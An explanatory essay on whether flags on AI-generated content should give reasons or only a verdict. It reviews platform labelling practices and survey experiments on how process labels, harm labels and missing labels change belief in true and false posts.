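# Should Flags on AI-Generated Content Give Reasons or Only a Verdict?

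## How content gets flagged, and what a reason adds

Social media platforms, newsrooms and schools use automated systems to flag content that may be AI-generated or misleading. A flag may be a line of text under a video, a banner across a photograph or a percentage beside a student's essay. Most flags are bare labels, which give only a verdict. Some come with an explanation, such as a link to the original photograph, a note about a distorted hand or a record of the program that made the file. Detectors miss some generated content and flag some authentic content by mistake (a false positive), so it matters whether people who see a flag have any way to judge it.

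An AI-generated picture from November 2024 illustrates the difference. It appears to show the boxer Mike Tyson in the ring with a Palestinian flag, around the time of his fight against the YouTuber Jake Paul on 15 November. One Facebook post of it was shared more than 8,400 times, according to *Pictures of Mike Tyson with Palestinian flag appear to be AI-generated*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. A platform could label the post only "AI-generated", or it could pass on the flaws that fact-checkers at the German news agency DPA noticed. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a survey experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan that used the picture, lists them. The tattoo on Tyson's face differs in shape and intensity from the one in verified photographs. The picture also lacks the chest tattoo in memory of his daughter that appears in posts from December 2023 onwards. The flag does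 not fold as real cloth would, its print looks wrong, and the sponsors' logos on the ring ropes are blurred or missing.

A reader who sees only the verdict has to decide whether to trust whoever applied it. With the list of reasons, the reader can look for the tattoo in a 2024 photograph of Tyson, and can judge some points weaker than others, since logos are blurred in plenty of ordinary photographs. Volunteers on X wrote both kinds of flag in Community Notes, the platform's system of user-written corrections. One note, dated 18 November 2024, reads "This image is AI generated" and adds four links (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). Another in the same archive, dated a month later, mentions the missing tattoo.

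### From signal to label

An automated flag is the result of several steps, each of which discards information. The system first reads a signal, which can be a pattern in the pixels, data attached to the file, a mark the generator hid in the content, or the uploader's declaration.

When the signal is a pattern in the pixels, a detector (a model trained on real and generated images) reduces it to a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score doesn't show what the detector found or where in the image it was. Garbled lettering on a pair of shorts could produce 0.83, and so could faint noise across the whole frame. A score of 0.83 also doesn't mean an 83 percent chance that the image is AI-made, unless someone has checked the detector's scores against known cases and adjusted them to match.

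The operator then picks a threshold score, say 0.80, above which the system flags an item. As a made-up example, suppose one upload in twenty is AI-generated, and at this threshold the detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million uploads, it flags 45,000 AI-generated items and 9,500 authentic ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer authentic items but miss more AI-generated ones. Viewers don't see the score, the threshold or the error rates, so they can't tell a flagged item that scored 0.81 from one that scored 0.99, or know that an unflagged item scored 0.79.

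The label is a fixed phrase, so it can leave out how much AI was used and what kind of signal triggered the flag. In 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, applied its "Made with AI" label to content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. The company changed the wording to "AI info", as Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* recounts. Data attached to a file can trigger a label without any score or threshold, but someone who sees only the label cannot tell whether that data or a score triggered it.

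The explanation, if there is one, comes last and can be produced in two ways. The system can keep something from the earlier steps, such as a heatmap laid over the image to show which regions most affected the score. Or a person or language model can look at the content afresh and describe what seems wrong with it. The second method can give reasons that are true of the content but played no part in the decision. For example, a detector might flag the Tyson picture because of pixel noise while the accompanying text points to the missing tattoo. That text would be grounded, because the tattoo really is missing, but not faithful, because the score came from the pixel noise.

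### Synthetic and false are different claims

A flag can mean that AI made the content or that the content is misleading. Either can be true without the other, so there are four cases.

The Tyson picture is both AI-made and misleading. A video of someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world is AI-made but not misleading, and YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists it as an example of content that needs no disclosure. Real footage with a false caption is misleading but not AI-made. Full Fact checked a video of a burning ship that users had shared as a recent attack, and found that it showed a 2020 fire aboard the USS Bonhomme Richard in San Diego. The six authentic images in the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which are photographs of real events from news outlets' social media accounts, are neither AI-made nor misleading.

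Detecting AI does not catch all deception. Neither a perfect detector nor a perfect record of the camera that filmed the ship video would reveal the deception, because the falsehood is in the caption. AI detection also misses deceptive edits made without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the clip did not violate the company's manipulated-media policy, because nobody had used AI to alter it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*.

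Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between labels in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Process labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how content was made, while harm labels, such as "Misleading", warn that it may deceive. A detector's score can support a process label, but a harm label also requires someone to establish what the post claims and whether the claim is true.

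In practice the two types of label overlap. The harm label that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested is headed "Misleading", but the line beneath reads "This post contains media generated with artificial intelligence and may be misleading". Because it contains both claims, comparing it with the plain "AI-generated" label measures the effect of adding a warning to the disclosure, not the difference between the two types. Readers also treat process labels as evidence about truth. In two surveys in late 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images, some of them labelled. On average, respondents rated every label, including those that only described process, as at least somewhat helpful for telling whether the content was true. Inferring from a process label that the content was misleading was correct in those surveys, because all the images were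 misleading, but it would be wrong for an AI-made illustration of a true story. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises this concern, that labels may lower belief in true information.

Lawmakers still have a political reason to label how content was made rather than whether it misleads. Deciding what misleads means judging content, and they are wary of giving a few companies more power to do that. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* observes that lawmakers often treat the method of manipulation as a proxy for its meaning. This proxy is convenient, but it fails in cases like the burning ship.

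### Explaining the system and explaining the item

An explanation of a flag can be system-level or item-level. "We label content when we detect industry signals of AI use" is system-level, because it describes how flags come about in general and reads the same under every post. "This man's chest tattoo is missing" is item-level, because it concerns one picture and would be false of most others. A system-level explanation can help a person decide how far to trust a platform's labels overall, but not whether a particular label is a mistake.

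Item-level reasons come in four kinds, which differ a good deal in strength:

- A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that identifies the device or program that made or edited it.
- A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into content and that a matching detector can find.
- An artifact is a visible or statistical defect left by generation or editing, such as gibberish lettering.
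- Outside context is anything beyond the file that bears on it, such as the original photograph, other footage of the event or a denial from the person shown.

Fact-checkers of the Tyson picture relied on the last two. Full Fact noted gibberish text on the shorts in many versions and a red triangle pointing the wrong way on the flag. It also found no coverage of the event that included the image, and obtained a denial from Tyson's publicist. Asiedu (2024), in *No, Mike Tyson didn't pose with Palestinian flag before Jake Paul fight*, pointed to video of Tyson's pre-match appearances without a flag. The Indian news site The Quint found the picture on Threads and Instagram on 13 November, two days before the fight, so any caption placing the scene on fight night is false, regardless of who or what made the picture. The missing tattoo has features of both kinds, because it is a defect in the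 image that only someone who has seen other photographs of Tyson can recognise.

Readers can easily mistake a detector's verdict for an additional reason. The Quint also ran the picture through a tool from TrueMedia, which returned "substantial evidence of manipulation". The result doesn't specify any of that evidence, though it sounds like a finding about the image. Sellers (2024), in *Image Of Mike Tyson Posing With Palestinian Flag Is AI-Generated*, also cites a TrueMedia scan, along with a media forensics expert's opinion. The scan and the opinion support the conclusion for readers who already trust the tool and the expert, but they don't give readers anything to look for in the picture.

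What a reason adds depends on who reads it. It helps readers if it improves their discernment, the gap between how much they believe or share true items and how much they believe or share false ones. An explanation that made them doubt everything equally would not do this. Moderators and journalists treat a detector's output as advice, so they need to know when to overrule it. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A photographer whose authentic picture is labeled "AI-generated" wants to know what to contest and what proof would settle the matter. Forgers also read explanations and may use a list of defects to fix their work, so it matters how much each disclosed reason helps the next fake avoid detection.

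### What platforms show at the end of 2026

The labels most people see on large platforms are process labels, and the explanations behind them are mainly system-level. Facebook, Instagram and Threads put an "AI info" label on content that has a recognised signal that AI created it. If the signal indicates only that AI modified the content, the information appears in a menu instead of on the post, according to Meta's help page. The page describes the signals in general terms and warns that not all AI content contains them. *Instagram AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) also describes an "AI-generated profile" label for accounts that feature an AI-generated person.

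YouTube made its AI label more prominent in 2026. The label now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, while disclosures for unrealistic or slightly altered content stay in the expanded description. In May the company also began automatically labelling undisclosed photorealistic AI content. YouTube says in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that it does this using "new internal signals", which it does not name. According to YouTube's help page, creators can reverse most automatic labels, but not labels based on YouTube's own AI tools, a provenance record in the C2PA format (the main industry standard) or a manual review. YouTube therefore treats some grounds for a label as firmer than others, but it uses the same label format for all realistic AI content.

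TikTok discloses a little more. Its labels distinguish between content that its detection models identified, content that the creator declared and content made with TikTok's own tools, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). Viewers can therefore tell when a model flagged the content, but not what it detected. By mid-2026 TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, according to C2PA, the coalition behind the standard.

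X's plans go furthest towards giving a reason for each flagged post. In November 2026 its head of brand safety showed examples of labels, still in development, that explained why the system flagged a post and how the post's author used AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that these details should make it easier for creators to dispute a flag, and that X could use their objections to train the detector.

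Flags at Meta began to carry greater consequences the following month, when Instagram announced on 2 December that it would remove realistic AI content from recommendations if the creator had not labelled it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the company conceded its systems "may not always get this right" and offered a review on request. Facebook adopted the same rule. It will notify creators that their reach is limited, and they can then declare the AI use or ask for a review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. A creator who did not use AI can only ask for a review, and will find it harder to argue the case without knowing what the system detected.

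Platforms that offer more detail about a flag often put it behind a tap, and hardly anyone opens it. Meta reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed "AI info" labels on non-advertising content more than 380 billion times and recorded just over 26 million actions on them, such as clicking to learn more, or about seven actions per 100,000 displays. Instagram had over a trillion displays and over 60 million actions, or about six per 100,000. Many of those labels must have gone unread, so the rate among people who noticed them was surely higher. Even so, nearly everyone who is shown the flag sees only the words "AI info" and not the explanation.

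## What a bare label does to belief in the marked post

Almost nobody opens the explanation behind a flag, so most of the flag's effect on belief has to come from the few words on the post itself. There is a good case for keeping the label that short. A fixed phrase takes little work to apply, because nobody has to study each post and write about it, and a person scrolling through a feed can read it in a second. People also say they want such labels. In a survey reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), 75.7 percent of participants who had just seen AI labels on news posts said they would like them on real platforms. In the project's focus groups, one participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Labels also lower belief in the posts that carry them, at least when those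 posts are misleading.

### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence for that last point comes from two survey experiments that Wittenberg and colleagues ran in late 2023. Each respondent saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, drawn from a set of 14 posts in the first experiment and 29 in the second. Some respondents also saw a small banner beneath the image. Everyone then said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, did an unrelated task to distract them, and rated how much they believed the post's main claims. The effects on belief therefore outlasted a brief delay, but the experiments can't show how quickly those effects fade.

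The first experiment, with 3,223 people, compared four labels. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These shifts are small. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves the average reader from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.27 to about the 39th. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was barely statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24), and the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not significant.

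In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, the researchers varied whether the label said that someone had altered the image, that AI had generated it, or neither. They separately varied whether the label warned that the image "could mislead people". On average, the AI statement lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations and the warning lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered belief by 0.34, the largest effect in either experiment, but neither part made the other more effective.

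The "AI-Generated" label had much less effect on what people said they would do with the post. In both experiments, its effect on willingness to share was close to zero (−0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, neither significant), whereas the three other labels in the first experiment all made people less willing to share. A platform that mainly wants to stop a fake from spreading would gain little from this label.

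Because every image was misleading, a label that made people distrust any post it appeared on would have scored just as well. To find out whether labels help people tell true from false, researchers also have to put them on true posts.

### When the marked claim is true

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the European Union. Participants judged whether the claims in news posts were true. The posts paired human-made or AI-made images with true or false claims, in all four combinations. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI-made image, and a third saw the same label applied with some errors.

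The researchers reasoned that if the label made people think harder about the marked posts, they should get better at judging both the true and the false ones. If people took the label as a sign of falsehood, they should get better at rejecting false claims and worse at accepting true ones. The results fit the second prediction. When an AI image accompanied a false claim, participants correctly rejected the claim 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without. When an AI image accompanied a true claim, the groups that saw labels were less likely to accept it. The odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model imply that acceptance fell from about 45 percent to about 40 percent for a typical participant and post. By that estimate, labels reduced correct answers on true posts more than they increased them on false ones.

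The same survey measured discernment with a statistic called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the share of true claims that a person rates as true, FA is the share of false claims rated as true, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A person who can't tell true from false at all scores zero. Someone who accepts half of the true claims and 32 percent of the false ones scores about 0.47, which was the average in the group without labels. The average in the groups with labels was 0.41, a slight and barely significant difference (p = 0.046). Part of the difference comes from unlabelled posts, because participants who saw labels elsewhere believed more false claims beside human-made photographs. There is no sign here that labels make people better at judging news, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they make people worse.

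One weakness of the design is that the true posts with AI images were partly artificial. The researchers could not find enough real examples on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of misleading posts to make them true. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 respondents, also found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

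Written news shows a similar pattern. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed Americans 16 headlines, half of them true, in versions written by journalists or by ChatGPT. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, regardless of whether the headline was true or who wrote it. A label reading "False", which the researchers put only on false headlines, lowered them by 9.33 points.

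Most of these studies recruited volunteers from online panels, who may not react as the wider public does. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. All the participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a line at the end labeling it as generated by ChatGPT. That line lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The effect is small, but it is the best estimate available for a whole population.

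A preprint on political images, *It Works When It Works*, reports a different result. Labels made people think that humans had been less involved in creating an image, but did not change how true people thought it was or whether they intended to engage with it.

In a Chinese experiment published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate the credibility of eight short posts that ChatGPT had written in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. Four gave correct information about food safety or disease prevention, and four contained rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random for each reader, carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the misinformation, so labels that had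 the same effect on real platforms would be worse than no labels.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, while a correct explanation loses the credit readers would give a human expert. They also think that favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain why their result differs from Western ones. But a label that merely made readers less sure of themselves could produce much the same results. It would pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, and the researchers had deliberately chosen correct posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and misleading posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. The study used only eight posts on two topics, and Western experiments have found that labels lower belief in misinformation, so the rise in belief in misleading posts needs replicating before anyone bases a policy on it.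 The fall for correct posts is more credible because so many other studies found it too.

### Persuasion and attention

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label makes a text's argument less persuasive, which is a separate question from whether it makes readers doubt the text's accuracy. In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The participants then read a message in favour of the policy and answered again. GPT-4o had written every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

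The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Disbelief in the label can't explain the result, since 94.6 percent of the people who saw it accepted that AI had written the message. The label also made no significant difference to ratings of the message's accuracy or to willingness to share it. Older participants, however, responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

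This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that labels will make AI propaganda less persuasive, but the conditions favored the messages. The label described the AI as an expert, which no platform does. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and had picked subjects on which few people hold firm views. So the experiment shows that a label need not weaken an accurate argument, but it does not show how a label would affect a dishonest one. The British experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. The ChatGPT line lowered the article's perceived accuracy and slightly reduced interest in universal basic income, but did not change support for the policy.

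A label can also fail because people don't take it in. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California. The picture was either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched image generated by DALL·E, and each appeared with or without a line underneath stating its source. The researchers then asked participants whether AI had generated the picture.

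| Picture shown | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated. Participants could only answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing. But the label should have settled the question for those who saw it, because it appeared directly under the picture and participants spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page. Yet only about half of those who saw the label answered correctly.

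The newsletter column shows how many people asked to receive a weekly email from the outlet, and the differences between the four groups are not significant. However, people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the outlet lower, even when the photograph was real. Some of that gap may exist because readers who already distrust the news are more likely to suspect AI. Adena and colleagues therefore also used the random assignment of labels to isolate the effect of belief. They again found that believing the image was AI-generated lowered ratings of the outlet, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether belief affected them.

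### From "made by AI" to "false"

The main objection to bare process labels draws these findings together:

1. An "AI-generated" label says how content was made.
2. Readers take it as a sign that what the content says is false.
3. AI-made content is often true, or makes no factual claim at all.
4. The label therefore leads readers to disbelieve true content.

Readers seem to understand at least that the label is about the content's origin. Respondents in the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues rated the "AI-Generated" label 0.65 standard deviations higher than the "Misleading" label for helping them understand how the content was made.

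The claim that readers infer falsity is too strong. Altay and Gilardi found that the "AI-generated" label had less than a third of the effect of the "false" label, whereas the effects would be similar if readers thought the two meant the same thing. In their second experiment, people assumed that a labelled headline was made entirely by AI, with no human supervision. One participant in the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, who saw a label under one picture, said, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Readers usually seem to infer that nobody checked the content, which makes it somewhat less likely to be true.

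Whether that inference is a mistake depends on how often AI-made posts are false. Suppose one news post in ten on a platform has an AI-made image, and 60 percent of those posts are false, compared with 20 percent of the rest. A reader who knows nothing else about a post should think it 76 percent likely to be true, and should lower that to 40 percent on learning that its image is AI-made. The label would then be useful evidence, even though it would count unfairly against the true posts that carry it. If posts with AI-made images were false no more often than others, any drop in belief would be an error.

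None of these experiments measured what share of real posts with AI images are false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had trouble finding true ones, but that doesn't tell us much because they looked on fact-checking sites, which collect falsehoods. The share will also change. If more newsrooms illustrate accurate stories with generated pictures, the label will become weaker evidence of falsehood, and readers who learned to distrust labelled posts will be wrong more often.

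So the objection is right about individual posts, since a true story with a labelled AI image loses some belief that it deserves. The loss is modest, and *It Works When It Works* suggests that it doesn't always happen. The bigger problem for the case for bare labels is that the benefit and the harm have the same cause. A process label lowers belief in a false post because readers treat AI origin as a reason to doubt it, and they doubt true posts for the same reason.

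### Whether clearer wording would be enough

A defender of bare labels could accept all this and argue that the problem is the wording. If readers think "AI-generated" means more than it does, a platform could explain the term without saying why it flagged a particular post.

Altay and Gilardi tested this idea directly in their second experiment. They gave some participants a definition of the label before showing them labelled headlines. In one definition, AI had only improved the clarity and style of the text. In another it had written a first draft, and in the third it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label made people sceptical when they saw no definition or the one in which AI had done everything. With either of the other definitions, the scepticism disappeared.

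The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers some further support. Before reading the article, half of the participants saw a short text explaining that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news outlets had begun to use it. The label reduced perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less among these participants, although the researchers had expected the text to make the label more damaging. That difference is about as large as the label's average effect. In mid-2024, when the experiment took place, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity contributed to the penalty, the penalty may have shrunk since then without any change to the labels.

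Clearer wording can therefore correct some of the error without giving reasons for each individual flag, but it mainly helps with content in which AI played a small part. An illustration generated from scratch would need something like the strongest definition, and readers remained sceptical when given that definition. The platform also has to know how much AI contributed, which cannot be determined from a detector's score, because putting a reassuring definition on the wrong post would introduce a new error.

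Where the wording works and readers stop counting AI involvement against true posts, they will presumably stop counting it against false ones too. The label would still disclose a post's origin, but it would no longer protect anyone from misinformation, and that protection was a large part of the argument for labeling.

A platform that wants to lower belief in false posts can do so more directly by labelling them as false, as Altay and Gilardi recommend. That label also gives no reasons, yet it lowered belief far more than the AI label did in their experiment, so a label does not need reasons to lower belief in the right posts. But somebody has to check the claim first. A platform that skipped that step and added "could mislead people" to the AI label on everything its detector caught would probably lower belief in true posts even further, because that combination had the largest effect on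 belief in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues.

Readers also have to see the definition. Altay and Gilardi showed participants theirs during a survey. On Facebook, readers have to tap to see the text that explains "AI info", and hardly anyone does. The definition would have to go on the post itself, which would sacrifice some of the brevity that made bare labels attractive.

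## How labels change belief in unmarked posts

Labels can also change what people believe about unmarked posts. Once readers know that a platform labels AI-generated images, they may assume an unmarked image is genuine. Researchers call this rise in belief the implied truth effect or, for images, the implied authenticity effect. Most posts are unmarked, including every fake the detector missed. A slight rise in belief across all the missed fakes could therefore cancel out a larger fall in belief in the few the platform caught.

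Labels can also lower belief in unlabelled posts. Seeing "AI-generated" under one picture reminds people that convincing fakes exist, and they may start to doubt genuine photographs too. This general scepticism doesn't depend on reasoning about what a missing label means. An experiment that compares people who saw some labels with people who saw none measures only the sum of the two effects, so a result near zero could mean that neither occurred or that they cancelled out.

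### Warnings from fact-checkers

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first demonstrated the effect with fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels. In 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half from fabricated stories. One group saw no warnings. The other saw Facebook's tag at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

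The tag lowered the rated accuracy of tagged headlines by 0.032. Untagged headlines were rated 0.011 more accurate than in the group that saw no tags, and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines. That increase was about a third as large as the tag's effect on tagged headlines. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag or didn't understand it. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5 percent answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

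The second experiment, in 2019, used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, who had all said they were willing to share political content online, each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing them. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines. A third group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

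| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, nearly half as large as the 13.7-point fall for stamped ones. Willingness to share true headlines rose less, so the rise across all unstamped headlines was again about a third as large as the fall for stamped ones.

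Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the spillover. Pennycook and colleagues had predicted this, because a missing stamp now meant only that nobody had checked the headline. The share of participants who thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3 percent to 16.0 percent. But willingness to share unstamped headlines fell below its original level, even for true headlines that no fact-checker had reached. General scepticism might explain the drop, or unstamped headlines may have looked worse beside those stamped "TRUE".

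The warnings still did much more good than harm. Counting stamped and unstamped headlines together, people who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines, compared with about 21 percent for those who saw "FALSE" stamps and 17 percent for those who saw both kinds. Willingness to share true headlines rose slightly in both groups that saw stamps. But the stamps covered three quarters of the false headlines, far more than fact-checkers could label on a real platform.

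### AI labels on images

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels in the experiment that included the Mike Tyson picture. In April 2025 they recruited 877 Instagram users in Germany and showed each one 12 posts in random order, six with authentic photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, carried a label, which was "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. For every post, participants answered "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic).

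Both labels lowered ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09. The Tyson picture averaged 0.39 without a label and about 0.25 with either one. To measure the spillover, the researchers compared ratings of unlabelled images between people who had already seen a label and people who had not. Ratings were 0.019 higher among those who had seen one (95 percent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), a rise about one fifth as large as the direct effect.

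Whether that rise is harmful depends on which images it applies to. The rise was 0.024 for authentic photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not. A rise for authentic photographs alone would be good, because people would then be better at telling real unlabelled images from AI ones. But the difference between the two rises was not significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to establish whether they differ. The sample was also young and confident online, with an average age of 31 and only four people aged 65 or over.

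Two other projects have tested whether AI labels have this effect. In the experiments reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, people who saw labels on only some of the AI-generated content rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. The second experiment in *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change in how strongly people believed that humans had made the unlabelled AI images. According to its analysis, seeing labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Separating two such effects usually requires assumptions that random assignment cannot guarantee, so the overall result is firmer evidence than the estimates of each effect. Together, the experiments suggest that AI labels raise belief in unlabelled images, but only slightly and perhaps not in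 every setting.

### What a missing label is worth as evidence

Treating a missing label as a sign of authenticity is not necessarily an error. Pennycook and colleagues built a model of a reader who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. They found that such a reader would always trust unlabelled headlines more once some others carried warnings. For AI labels, let *a* be the share of posts that are authentic and *c* the share of fakes that get a label, which can be called coverage. If authentic posts never get a label by mistake, then

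P(authentic | no label) = a / [a + (1 − a)(1 − c)]

The numerator is the share of all posts that are authentic, and the denominator adds the share that are fake but unlabelled. In the German experiment both *a* and *c* were 0.5, which gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. Counting posts gives the same result, since six of the nine unlabelled posts were authentic. A reader who knew the mix, trusted the labels and had no other information should have raised their belief in an unlabelled post from 0.50 to 0.67. The observed rise was 0.019, about a ninth of that increase.

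The two numbers are not directly comparable, because ratings are not probabilities. A rating of 0.6 does not mean that someone would accept a bet at 60 percent, and a person whose confidence rises from 50 to 67 percent may give nearly the same rating. The ratings are better evidence of the direction of a change in belief than of its size.

The participants also didn't know that half the images came from AI or that half of those would carry a label, and someone who expected few fakes had less reason to change their mind. General scepticism may have offset part of the rise too.

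They could also see the images, and they judged many of them correctly without help. Unlabelled authentic photographs averaged 0.63 and unlabelled AI images 0.27. Their judgment doesn't explain the gap, because at 50 percent coverage a missing label should double the odds that an image is authentic, whatever the reader thought of it before. If the ratings were probabilities, someone starting from either average should have moved up by about 0.15.

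People underused the labels too. Labelled images still averaged 0.18, although someone who trusted the label and took it to mean the event was invented would have answered close to zero. People responded even less to missing labels, which is unsurprising, since they have to notice that a label is absent.

A missing AI label is much weaker evidence of a post's truth than of its origin. On the made-up platform from the previous section, where posts with AI-made images are false more often than the rest, a post has a 76 percent chance of being true. If the platform labels half of the AI images, the chance for an unlabelled post is 78 percent, and even perfect labelling would raise it only to 80 percent. Readers may not separate the two inferences, since labels on other posts made people in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues more inclined to believe false claims shown with unlabelled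 photographs.

### How much depends on coverage

The German experiment labelled half of its fakes, but on real platforms the share varies and is often lower. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. Among 400 posts found through search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33 percent) carried a platform label. The researchers also uploaded content from ten AI tools with its standard provenance signals intact, and the platforms labelled 61 percent of it.

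The table applies the formula to these figures. The middle column uses the German mix, in which half the images are fakes. The last column uses the audit's mix, in which 11 percent of the posts were deepfakes, and treats the rest as authentic.

| Share of fakes labelled | Unlabelled posts that are authentic, if half of all posts are fakes | The same, if 11% are fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 89% |
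| 33% | 60% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 61% | 72% | 96% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

In a feed like the one in the audit, labels give readers little reason to change their minds about unlabelled posts, because most of those posts were authentic anyway. At 33 percent coverage, readers' confidence that an unlabelled post is authentic should rise by about three percentage points. Participants in the German experiment may have judged the posts as they would those in their ordinary feeds, in which case a small response was about right.

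The table also shows that the more fakes a platform labels, the more believable each unlabeled fake becomes, because readers who rely on labels have more reason to trust posts without one. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, this harm never outweighs the benefit of disbelieving the labeled fakes. If half of all posts are fakes and the platform labels 90 percent of them, that reader gives each unlabeled fake a 91 percent chance of being authentic, but only one fake in ten is unlabeled. Averaged over all fakes, the reader's belief that a fake is authentic falls from 50 percent without labels to 9 percent with them.

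Real readers don't respond that strongly to labels, so labeling only some fakes could leave them worse off than no labels. Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake by *W* and raises belief in each missed fake by *S*. Average belief in fakes falls only if the share of fakes labeled exceeds S / (S + W). Pennycook and colleagues put this threshold at about one third. Their sharing results for false headlines imply 32 percent, and their accuracy ratings imply 26 percent. The German results imply 17 percent, because the spillover was smaller relative to the direct effect.

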